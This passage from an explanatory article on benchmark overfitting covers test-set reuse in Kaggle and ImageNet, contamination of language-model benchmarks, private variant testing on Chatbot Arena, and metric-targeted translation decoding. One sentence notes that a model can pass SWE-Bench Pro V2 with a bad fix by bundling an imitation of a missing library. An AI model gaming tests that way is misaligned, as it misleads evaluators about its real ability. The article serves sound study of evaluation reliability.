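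| Decoding brain recordings | 1,745 | 2,313 | Only seven people, and a split that was not random |
| Detecting the surface under a robot | 852 | 853 | Pieces of the same recordings, not split at random |

A small test set makes overfitting easier, but it also produces gaps by chance. With 90 items, the score of a program that is right 80% of the time has a standard deviation of about four points. Averaging over a thousand entries doesn't remove this error, because all of them are scored on the same 90 items. If those items happen to be easy, every public score is too high. In the five exceptions, the gap also shrank among the very best entries, where adaptive submissions should have made it largest. Roelofs and colleagues therefore did not count these contests as examples of overfitting from reuse.

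Most of the exceptions under the other metrics had similar explanations. Some hosts split the items by date or by person, and some let entrants know which items were public. In a contest on cancer treatment, a team found the first-stage test data and labels on a public website, and the host had to release a second test set. The exceptions also include the cervical cancer contest in which Whitehill extracted every public label. Roelofs and colleagues attribute the gap between its public and private scores to the two-stage test set, but at least one entrant's public score there was entirely fake.

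Based on the accuracy contests, they suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum test set size for protection against overfitting, but note that a reliable recommendation would need broader evidence. They did not study contests in which entrants predict a quantity instead of a class. They also left out metrics that few contests used, which excluded an unusually clear case of overfitting in the Higgs boson contest. Among almost 2,000 participants, Luboš Motl's team ranked first on the public leaderboard and eighth on the final one. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise the public score. When the organizers plotted the team's score against one of those settings, the public curve had a sharp peak that was missing from the private curve.

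### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Most research benchmarks have no private half, so measuring overfitting requires new test items. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made them for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers had competed on both for almost a decade. The team took new images from the original sources, followed the original labelling instructions as closely as they could, and assembled 2,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

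Every model did worse on the new test images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 83% to 72%. Chance could explain only a point or two of each drop. The rest had to come either from years of reusing the original test sets or from a difference between the old and new images.

To tell these apart, Recht and colleagues compared models of different ages. Later models came from more rounds of tuning on the same test, so if reuse had inflated the scores, later models should have lost more. They lost less, and the order of the models hardly changed. Straight lines fitted the results well:

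CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

On CIFAR-10, a model that improved from 90% to 95% on the old images would typically improve from about 79% to 88% on the new ones.

The steep slope does not mean that later models coped better with new images. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model in which each image has a difficulty, each program has a skill, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference. If all the new images are harder by the same amount s, then

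new accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − s)

where Φ is again the normal distribution function. With s = 0.45, this turns 85.6% into 73% and 98.4% into about 95.5%, which matches the measured results for one of the weaker CIFAR-10 programs and for the strongest. The strongest lost fewer points only because it had been close to 100%. On this scale both lost the same amount, so the newer program had gained no extra advantage from reuse.

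For ImageNet, the required shift is about 0.31 for AlexNet, a network from 2012, and 0.36 for the best model tested. The difference amounts to about one and a half points of accuracy for the best model. It could be a small effect of reusing the test set, or the new images could vary more or less in difficulty than the old ones.

Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to harder images, and their experiment with ImageNet shows how easily a new test set can end up harder. They asked paid workers to select the images that showed a given class and recorded the share of workers who selected each image. They then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled images from each.

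| How the researchers chose images | Average share of workers selecting them | Average change in accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|---|
| To match the old test's selection rates | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from those above 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The most often selected in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

A choice that most papers would mention in a single line changed the average score by 14 points, which is as large as the spread among nearly all the neural networks tested.

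This explanation is incomplete. Workers selected the old test's images 71% of the time, so by this measure the first new set was no harder than the old one, yet accuracy on it fell by almost 12 points. The researchers conjecture that other small differences in the labelling caused the drop. They also could not rule out that reuse had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, which would leave the models' ranking unchanged. Testing that would have required keeping a random part of the original images hidden for years.

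### Why the effect was mild

One explanation is that competing models make much the same mistakes. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and found that, on average, two models were either both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but independent errors would have been both right or both wrong on only 62%.

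Two equally accurate models can score differently only because of the images on which they disagree. If they disagree on a share d of n images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of √(d/n). With ImageNet's 50,000 images, this is 0.17 percentage points when they disagree on 15% and 0.28 when they disagree on 38%. Comparing many similar models is therefore less likely to produce a false winner by chance. By the ordinary calculation, which ignores similarity, a researcher could test about 257,000 ImageNet models, chosen in advance, with a 95% chance that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Accounting for the measured similarity raises that number about fourfold. If submissions can depend on earlier scores, the proof needs further assumptions about how similar all the possible submissions are.

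This fits the small Kaggle contests. If two models disagree on 15% of 90 test items, the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about four points, so similarity offers little protection against overfitting. It is less clear whether similarity explains the mild results in the larger contests, because Kaggle entrants used many kinds of model. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that entries were alike because many entrants used the same software libraries, but they could not measure this.

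Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give a different reason. Learning that a guess is wrong reveals the right answer when there are two labels, but rules out only one possibility when there are 1,000. They prove that, for a modest number of submissions, an attacker who starts with no knowledge of which of m equally likely classes is correct for each example needs at least roughly m/2 times as many submissions as in the two-class case to gain the same advantage.

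They also tried to overfit to ImageNet on purpose, starting from a model that was right on 75.1% of the images. Using the model's predictions only as a rough guide, their attack gained 0.42 points after 5,200 submissions. It gained 3.0 points when they attacked only the 10,000 images on which the model was least confident and chose between its two most likely classes. A researcher is unlikely to overfit this way by accident.

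Having many classes may well have protected ImageNet from overfitting, but it cannot be the main reason overfitting was mild elsewhere. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and showed no more sign of overfitting from test set reuse than ImageNet did. Many of the Kaggle contests had two classes, and most of those also had small gaps.

The explanation that best fits the exceptions is that entrants rarely search as an attacker would. Blum and Hardt suggested that many may act only on changes that clearly help. Recht and colleagues point out that only models that already fit the training data well reach the test, which leaves far fewer candidates than the worst-case theory allows. Whitehill and Motl's team departed from this routine, and their public scores were misleading. Unlike the size of the test set, this protection depends on entrants' habits, and it could disappear if they used software to search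 directly for higher scores.

### When the test is in the training data

Developers train language models on huge collections of text, which may include a published test and its answers. This is called contamination, and it hardly arose in the 2019 studies. It can help a model do well on the test even if nobody has ever looked at a score. Adaptive reuse involves choosing models by their scores, and it can happen even when the test is not in the training data. For example, a developer may train ten versions of a model without using the test, then release the one that scores highest on it.

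*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, treats repeatedly selecting methods on a benchmark as effectively a form of contamination. Distinguishing this adaptive reuse from contamination is more useful because the remedies differ. Limiting feedback reduces adaptive reuse but does nothing about test items that are already on the web. Keeping test items secret prevents models from memorizing them, but developers can still overfit if they receive enough scores.

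A small experiment in *CoEval* (2026) shows how much contamination can distort a ranking. The researchers trained a model with half a billion parameters to memorize 200 public science questions. It then scored 100% on them, while GPT-4o mini, a much stronger model, scored 84.5%. On 100 new questions of the same kind, the small model scored 74% and GPT-4o mini 81%.

The first clean comparison on real models used GSM8k, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems that had become a standard test of reasoning. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model. They matched the two sets on the estimated number of steps and the size of the answers. When shown one new problem among four old ones, people picked out the new one 22% of the time,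 against 20% for guessing. People working under a time limit solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old ones, so the new set was probably no harder. The rebuilt ImageNet test had no comparable check.

Some models scored up to eight points lower on the new problems, and nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Phi-2 fell by six points but still solved more than half of the new problems, so it had not simply memorized answers.

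Zhang and colleagues then checked whether memorization explained the gaps. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen, and models that gave the GSM8k problems higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the link was loose. One of the most overfit models gave the problems a fairly low probability, while the Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8k problems, showed almost no gap. The researchers suggest that some developers had trained on very similar problems or used benchmark scores to choose which version to release. The second practice is adaptive reuse, which a comparison of old and new items cannot distinguish from contamination.

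A model with no gap may still have seen the test. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve new problems as well as the ones it has seen.

### Coding benchmarks

By 2026 most of the concern was about programming benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks drawn from 12 open-source Python projects, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Each task gives a model a problem report and the project's code, and the model must write a fix that passes a set of tests. The reports, code and original fixes were public before most current models were trained.

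There is suggestive direct evidence that models remember benchmark tasks. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which models recalled file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, against up to 53% for projects outside the benchmark. A model can reach the second figure without having seen the benchmark, so only the difference points to contamination. The same paper reports that OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed and blamed faulty tests for 59.4% of the failures. Such faults can make contamination more helpful, because when a test requires a detail that the task never mentions, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that reasons well.

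In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to a later OpenAI audit. The scores alone cannot show how much of this gain came from better programming. By October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) had repaired or retired 480 of the 731 tasks. It also blocked models from looking up the fixes during the test, but acknowledges that models may still have memorized them in training.

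A more direct comparison is to change familiar tasks and check whether scores hold. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated such a test on 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE. The modified versions, called MaxxBench, have different requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. These drops are larger than any on GSM1k but are weaker evidence of overfitting, because the changes may have made the tasks harder. Without a check on difficulty like Zhang and colleagues' timed trial, the drops are best read as upper estimates of overfitting.

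The same paper has stronger evidence of contamination in four base models, models that have not been through the final stages of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some went on to produce other questions from the same test, word for word and with the official answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and 80% of those in GSM8k. In one case it copied a spelling mistake. The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every reproduced item as wrong.

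| Base model | Original average | Average with reproduced items counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last. The second column does not estimate how the models would do on new questions, since a model might have solved some of the reproduced items anyway. ERNIE's HumanEval score, for example, falls from 100% to under 4%, which surely understates its ability to program. The method can also miss contamination, because it counts only exact copies. The results show that the original ranking cannot be trusted, but finding the right one would require new questions.

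### What new items cannot detect

These comparisons use new test items but the same metric, so they cannot detect metric gaming. If a CASP team shrank its predicted structures to raise GDT_TS, its scores on old and new proteins would agree, and a study like Recht and colleagues' would find no overfitting.

The coding benchmark *SWE-Bench Pro V2* runs every fix in a clean copy of the project, so changes made outside the submitted code have no effect. A model can still pass with a bad fix by including an imitation of a missing library in it. Writing 731 new tasks with the same kind of tests would leave that loophole open, so the benchmark relies on a separate audit of the submitted code to catch it.

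## How a prize for first place rewards luck

Even when the test items are fresh and the metric is sound, the top score usually depends partly on luck, so a prize for first place favours entrants whose results vary a lot. Suppose 99 entrants' scores have the same average and a standard deviation of one point, while a hundredth entrant averages half a point less but has twice the standard deviation. The hundredth finishes first about 7% of the time, and each of the others about 1%. Entrants can exploit this by submitting many entries and keeping the best, or by making bold predictions that will turn out either very good or very bad.

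### The highest of several scores

Suppose N entries are equally good, with a true score of μ, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard error of σ. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score is on average

E[highest score] = μ + c_N · σ

where c_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution:

c_N = N ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(N−1) dx

Here φ is the normal density and Φ the distribution function used earlier.

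| Entries (N) | 2 | 5 | 10 | 27 | 50 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c_N | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 2.75 |

The best of 27 scores is therefore about two standard errors too high, although each score is unbiased on its own. Each further entry adds less to this bias. The bias is also smaller when entries make similar mistakes. If any two errors have a correlation of ρ, it shrinks to c_N · σ · √(1 − ρ), which is half its value for uncorrelated errors when ρ is 0.75.

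Real entries differ in quality too. If true quality varies between entries with a standard deviation of τ, the top score is on average c_N · √(σ² + τ²) above the mean, and quality accounts for a share τ²/(σ² + τ²) of that lead. With 27 entries and σ and τ both equal to 10 points, the winner's expected lead over the average entry is about 28 points, half from quality and half from luck. Someone who sees only the winning score cannot tell how much of the lead came from each.

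### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, ranks AI models by public vote. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

Pr(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes between them, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

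*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of Cohere's models to voters less often than proprietary rivals. They found that a company could test several unreleased variants under code names, see their scores and publish only the best. Meta had 27 variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten on the main leaderboard between January and March. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. They identified each variant's owner by asking the model who had made it, so some of these attributions may be wrong.

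Arena denied favouring anyone. It said any provider could submit as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that large laboratories submitted more because they built more. Arena counted nine unreleased models from Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as from OpenAI or xAI.

Arena also rejected the charge that its policy was "unstated", saying it had published rules on unreleased models in March 2024. A passage that Willison (2024) quoted the following month allows anonymous testing but doesn't mention testing several variants of one model. Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that this was allowed. A small laboratory could therefore have known about private testing without realizing it could enter 27 versions. Private testing was common by then. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counted over 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models.

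### How many points selection adds

The two sides' estimates of the benefit differ by a factor of about ten. In a summary, Singh and colleagues put the gain from ten variants at about 100 points, but in the main text they put the gain from twenty at about 50. Dividing each gain by c_N gives the implied spread in scores.

| Estimate | Variants | Gain in the top score | Implied spread (standard deviation) |
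|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary | 10 | about 100 points | 65 points |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | about 50 points | 27 points |
| Arena | 50 | about 11 points | 5 points |

Arena objected that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, instead of simulating votes. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, puts the true effect at "an order of magnitude less than claimed". The paper's May 2025 version does describe simulated votes, but the 100-point figure is probably left over from the earlier method.

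Part of the remaining difference comes from what each simulation counts. Arena simulated identical models, so its 11 points are pure luck. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in skill, so some of their 50 points come from a model that voters actually prefer.

A rough calculation supports Arena on how much luck can raise a score. If a model has n votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores are already settled, its score has a standard error of about 347/√n points. That is 6 points after 3,000 votes and 11 after 1,000, the minimum before Arena lists a model. The highest-scoring of 27 identical variants would then be overrated by about 13 points after 3,000 votes or 22 after 1,000, which is enough to pass several close rivals but far less than 100.

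Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the live site. They entered two copies of the same Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise, since the confidence intervals of roughly 20 points either way overlapped. This is true, but a provider who keeps the higher of two such scores gains about six points on average from noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between, and noise alone would rarely produce a gap that large. The researchers could not see the private scores of Meta's 27 variants, so how much Meta gained from them remains unknown.

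The effect of luck shrinks as Arena collects new votes after release. If a variant's score is 20 points too high after 1,000 private votes and Arena pools those with 3,000 new ones, the expected error falls to 5 points. Dropping the private votes would remove this error immediately. Arena can restrict votes by date. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, in July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onward, though it gave no reason.

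New votes do not help if the provider picked the variant that best suits Arena's voters but is no better for anyone else. In its reply, Arena treats selection as a benefit because a good benchmark should help providers find their best model. Willison objected that an earlier Arena statement had skipped the main problem, which was that vendors could test dozens of models and publish only one score. He thought this encourages gaming and hides how reliably a vendor builds good models.

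Llama 4 shows how the problem can arise. Meta entered an experimental version of its Maverick model on the leaderboard, which it had customized for human preference. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and it added the publicly available version to the site. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results", according to Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. His remark was about the model's published benchmarks in general, not Arena in particular.

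### Access to voters' prompts

Private variants also bring in data. A company that runs its own model for Arena sees every prompt that voters send to the model, while a company whose model runs on someone else's servers can request only a fifth of the data from its contests. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all prompts and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models with published parameters, and 8.9% to 41 fully open-source models.

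Arena objected that the figure for open models should be 40.9%, not the study's 8.8%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions, because the study's two open categories add up to 38.6%. Arena also said it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of contests, while no model from the startup Reka ever exceeded 3.3%.

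Old prompts are useful because some of them are submitted again. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena, using GPT-4o as the judge.

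| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, with no gain on MMLU. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and cannot show what would happen in live voting. Singh and colleagues had defended the choice by citing ArenaHard's 98.6% correlation with Arena's human rankings. That correlation compares different models, so it doesn't establish that a gain from training on Arena data would carry over to human votes. Similarly, GDT_TS and TR can be highly correlated and still disagree about a particular group. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model do well on Arena-like prompts, but it doesn't measure the gain in Arena points.

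### What Arena changed

Arena fully adopted one of the five recommendations made by Singh and colleagues and addressed parts of others. The right-hand column below describes Arena's policy in October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every variant's score and forbid withdrawals | Arena shares the results privately, and a provider can withdraw an unreleased model during testing. |
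| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Providers may test several, subject to Arena's capacity. The policy gives no number. |
| Retire open and proprietary models at equal rates | The policy contains no such rule. |
| Show models more often when their scores are uncertain | Public models usually have equal odds, with adjustments. The score calculation corrects for unequal exposure. |
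| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list. |

The last recommendation responded to a finding that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, though Arena's code listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort the ranking when voters' prompts change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the researchers retired one model just before the prompts shifted from one task to the other. The final ranking was completely different from the one produced when all four models kept competing, because the retired model's score reflected only the old mix of prompts.

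In September 2025 Arena began marking a model's score as "preliminary" if the model had been tested anonymously and did not yet have enough new votes. This rule is broader than the one Arena had promised in its reply, which covered only providers that tested more than ten variants in parallel. It is also vaguer, because Arena had specified 2,000 new votes in the reply. A provider that launches a model early on Arena must now confirm in writing that the tested version is the one it will release, which addresses the confusion over Maverick. In May 2026 Arena started counting votes from a new source, which narrows the confidence intervals and so makes the top score depend less on luck.

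Arena's policy dated April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, keeps the central rule that providers may test several variants and see the results in private. *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a paper from October 2026, still argues for distrusting preference rankings, citing the distortions that Singh and colleagues documented.

Arena has become a business whose customers include the companies it ranks. Its paid evaluation service reached $100 million in annualized revenue within eight months (Constantin, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, 2026). In October 2026, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). This business gives Arena a reason to accommodate large providers, although neither article offers evidence that money has affected a score.

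### Baidu and the ImageNet limit

The yearly ImageNet challenge kept its test labels on a server that scored at most two submissions per team each week. ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between late November 2014 and mid-May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days in March.

Baidu had announced a record error rate of 4.58%, against 4.82% for Google and 4.9% for Microsoft, according to the blog Zbigatron. The organizers disqualified the team. Baidu apologized for what it called a mistake, in a statement that appears in Engadget's *Baidu caught gaming recent supercomputer performance test* (2015). It dismissed the team leader after an internal inquiry. Chen, in the *South China Morning Post*, quotes Baidu's finding that the leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit. The team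 leader told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and the allegation of cheating was baseless.

Luck alone would have gained the team very little. The test set had 100,000 photographs, so an error rate near 4.6% has a standard error of about 0.07 percentage points. The rules would have allowed about 48 submissions over the period. Going from 48 to 200 raises c_N from 2.23 to 2.75, which would improve the best result by at most about 0.03 points. The team's lead over Google was 0.24 points. The greater danger was that the team could tune its model to the test set, as Matthew Zeiler, head of the AI company Clarifai, pointed out at the time. The published record doesn't show how much the team gained this way.

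### Five models and several groups in CASP

CASP openly allows each group to submit five models per protein and one laboratory to enter several groups. Counting only the best of the five rewards a group for submitting models that differ widely. Suppose two groups' models both average 80 on GDT_TS, but one group's five models have a standard deviation of 1 point and the other's have a standard deviation of 5. Their best models will average about 81.2 and 85.8, respectively.

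Under the "model 1" rule, each group names in advance the model it considers best. This removes the advantage if assessors rank groups only on those models. In the example, both groups would average 80 unless one could tell which of its models was best. A z-score floor of 0 similarly rewards uneven results across targets.

In the CASP16 ranking for single proteins by Yuan and colleagues, the top three groups all came from one laboratory. The rules allow this, and the result does not suggest misconduct. An average method would be unlikely to take all three places by chance, so the result isn't a sign of luck either. Groups that share methods tend to succeed and fail on the same proteins. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, entering three groups instead of one raises the laboratory's expected best result by only about a quarter of a standard error. For the same reason, the three places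 are not three independent successes. The best group from any other laboratory came fourth.

### Why a bold forecast can win

Some contests ask for probabilities, such as the chance that a team will win a game. Organizers usually score these forecasts with a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster who believes the probability is p gets the best expected score by reporting exactly p. A common example is the Brier penalty, (y − x)², where y is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The expected penalty is

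p(1 − y)² + (1 − p)y² = p(1 − p) + (y − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term, and the second is zero only for an honest report.

A prize for the best score removes this incentive. Suppose ten forecasters all believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, nine of them report 0.7, and the organizer breaks ties at random.

| The tenth forecaster's report | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't | Expected penalty | Chance of the prize |
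|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 10% |
| 0.71 | 0.0841 | 0.5041 | 0.2101 | 70% |
| 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 70% |

The tenth forecaster can report 1.0 and win outright whenever the event happens, although this raises the expected penalty from 0.21 to 0.30. A report of 0.71 would win just as often with almost no loss of accuracy, but only while the others stay at 0.7. If they exaggerate too, the tenth forecaster must exaggerate more to stay ahead.

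In one stable outcome, seven forecasters report 1 and three report 0, although all ten believe the probability is 70%. Each then has a 10% chance of the prize, and none can improve it by changing only their own report. The average report is still 0.7, so averaging the forecasts would lose nothing in this case, but the winner's forecast would be useless on its own.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) analyses this incentive for forecasters who care about both their own score and beating a rival. The more competitive forecaster should typically push probabilities toward 0 or 1, which can make someone with accurate beliefs look overconfident. A decision maker who knows about the incentive can correct for some of the exaggeration.

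Andrew Landgraf, who won Kaggle's yearly contest on the American college basketball tournament, March Machine Learning Mania, in 2017, deliberately aimed for rank over accuracy. In an interview quoted in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021), he said he modelled both the games and what competitors were likely to submit, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". One winner's account can't show how common this strategy is, or whether an honest forecast would have won that year anyway.

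Kaggle let each participant submit two entries in this contest, which made bold predictions safer. A participant could give a team a 100% chance of winning a game in one entry and 0% in the other, so one of the two was certain to gain on that game.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that always gives the prize to the same person for the same forecasts and results can make honesty strictly best for everyone. Their remedy is to let the scores set each forecaster's odds in a lottery. With n forecasters and a proper score R between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier penalty, forecaster i wins with probability

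f_i = 1/n + (1/n) · (R_i − average R of the other forecasters)

The probabilities add up to 1. A forecaster cannot affect the others' scores, so the only way to improve the odds is to raise R_i, and under a proper scoring rule the best way to do that is to report honestly. In the example above, reporting 1.0 gives the tenth forecaster a 10.9% chance of the prize if the event happens and 4.9% if it doesn't. The expected chance is 9.1%, compared with 10% for an honest report.

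The main drawback is that the best forecaster usually loses. With n forecasters, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, which is 20% for ten forecasters and 0.2% for a thousand. Real differences in accuracy are too small to bring anyone near this limit. If one forecaster's expected penalty is 0.16 and the other nine all have 0.21, the best one's chance is 10.5%. Witkowski and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that no honest mechanism for two forecasters and one event can do better without sometimes favouring the less accurate forecaster.

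For contests with many events, they propose holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but it can do so very slowly. With the penalties just given, the best of the ten would need roughly 40,000 independent events for a 95% chance of the prize, while a college basketball tournament has fewer than 70 games.

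In this version, honesty is also guaranteed to be the best strategy only if learning the outcome of one event would not change forecasters' beliefs about another. Basketball games fail this condition because a team's easy win in the first round is evidence about its chances in the second. The score must have upper and lower limits as well, which rules out log loss.

An organizer could instead pay every forecaster according to a proper score, without holding a contest. Witkowski and colleagues say few do this because a single large prize attracts more attention than many small payments and is cheaper to administer. They doubt that the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings would have drawn the same publicity without its $1 million award.

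## Translation systems that optimize the scoring metric

Machine translation teams can score their own work before submitting it, because anyone can download the leading metrics. For each test sentence, a team can produce a hundred translations, run the metric on each and submit the one that scores highest. In other competitions, a team usually has to submit all its versions and wait for the scores to find out which is best.

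WMT is a good place to see the consequences because people also judge the translations. This yearly evaluation began as a workshop in 2006 and is now the Conference on Machine Translation. The organizers collect recent texts, such as news articles, social media threads and speech from videos. Translation agencies produce a human translation of each text, called the reference, which entrants don't see. In 2025, professional annotators rated translations in about half of the 30 language pairs (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*).

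Neither new texts nor submission limits stop translation teams from tuning to the metric. In 2024 WMT allowed each team seven submissions per test set, but a team can run the metric on its own computers and score as many candidate translations as it likes.

### Metrics that predict human ratings

A sentence can have many good translations, so a translation metric cannot just measure the distance to one right answer, as GDT_TS does. Older metrics count overlaps with a reference translation, using word sequences in BLEU and character sequences in chrF. Both can give a good translation a low score if it uses different words from the reference.

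Learned metrics such as COMET and MetricX are neural networks trained on translations that people have rated. They predict a rating from a translation and a reference translation, and in some versions the original text as well. Quality estimation metrics, such as CometKiwi and MetricX-QE, need only the original and the translation. Learned metrics usually match human rankings better than BLEU or chrF, but they still make systematic errors.

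### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Translation programs often use greedy decoding, which adds the most probable next piece of text at each step. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead takes a random sample of complete translations and uses them as stand-ins for the missing reference:

1. Sample n candidate translations of the same text.
2. Score each candidate with the metric, treating each of the others in turn as the reference.
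3. Submit the candidate with the highest average.

If M(h, r) is the metric's score for candidate h against reference r, the program submits the h that maximizes

(1 / (n − 1)) · Σ M(h, r), summed over all the other candidates r

"Risk" here means expected loss. If the sample represents the plausible translations well, the winning translation has the best expected score, given that any of them could be the reference.

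Suppose a customer asks whether a parcel has been sent, and the program samples three translations of the reply. The scores are invented.

| Candidate | Score against A | Score against B | Score against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: It hasn't been shipped yet. | – | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| B: They haven't sent it yet. | 88 | – | 50 | 69 |
| C: It isn't in stock yet. | 62 | 52 | – | 57 |

The program submits A, the candidate most like the others. If the item had been out of stock in two of the three candidates, the program would probably have submitted one of those two, regardless of the original's meaning.

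Reranking with a quality estimation metric is simpler than MBR. The program scores each candidate translation against the original text and submits the one with the highest score. For 128 candidates, this requires 128 scores, while MBR requires 16,256. Neither method needs the secret reference translation, so a team can use both on the test itself without breaking any rule.

### How much the scores rose, and what people thought

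In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro to produce 128 translations of each passage in 14 language pairs. They then selected translations with one metric at a time and scored the results with all the others. The table compares three of these selections with greedy decoding. Higher scores are better except for MetricX and MetricX-QE, which predict an error score.

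| Metric used for scoring | Greedy | MBR with MetricX | Reranking with MetricX-QE | MBR with COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX | 1.58 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.16 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 1.02 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 85.5 | 84.4 | 84.7 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 79.0 | 78.3 | 79.3 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.9 | 84.4 | 87.4 |
| BLEURT, another learned metric | 77.3 | 76.6 | 75.6 | 78.1 |
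| chrF | 57.2 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 55.3 |
| BLEU | 26.4 | 18.1 | 17.6 | 23.2 |

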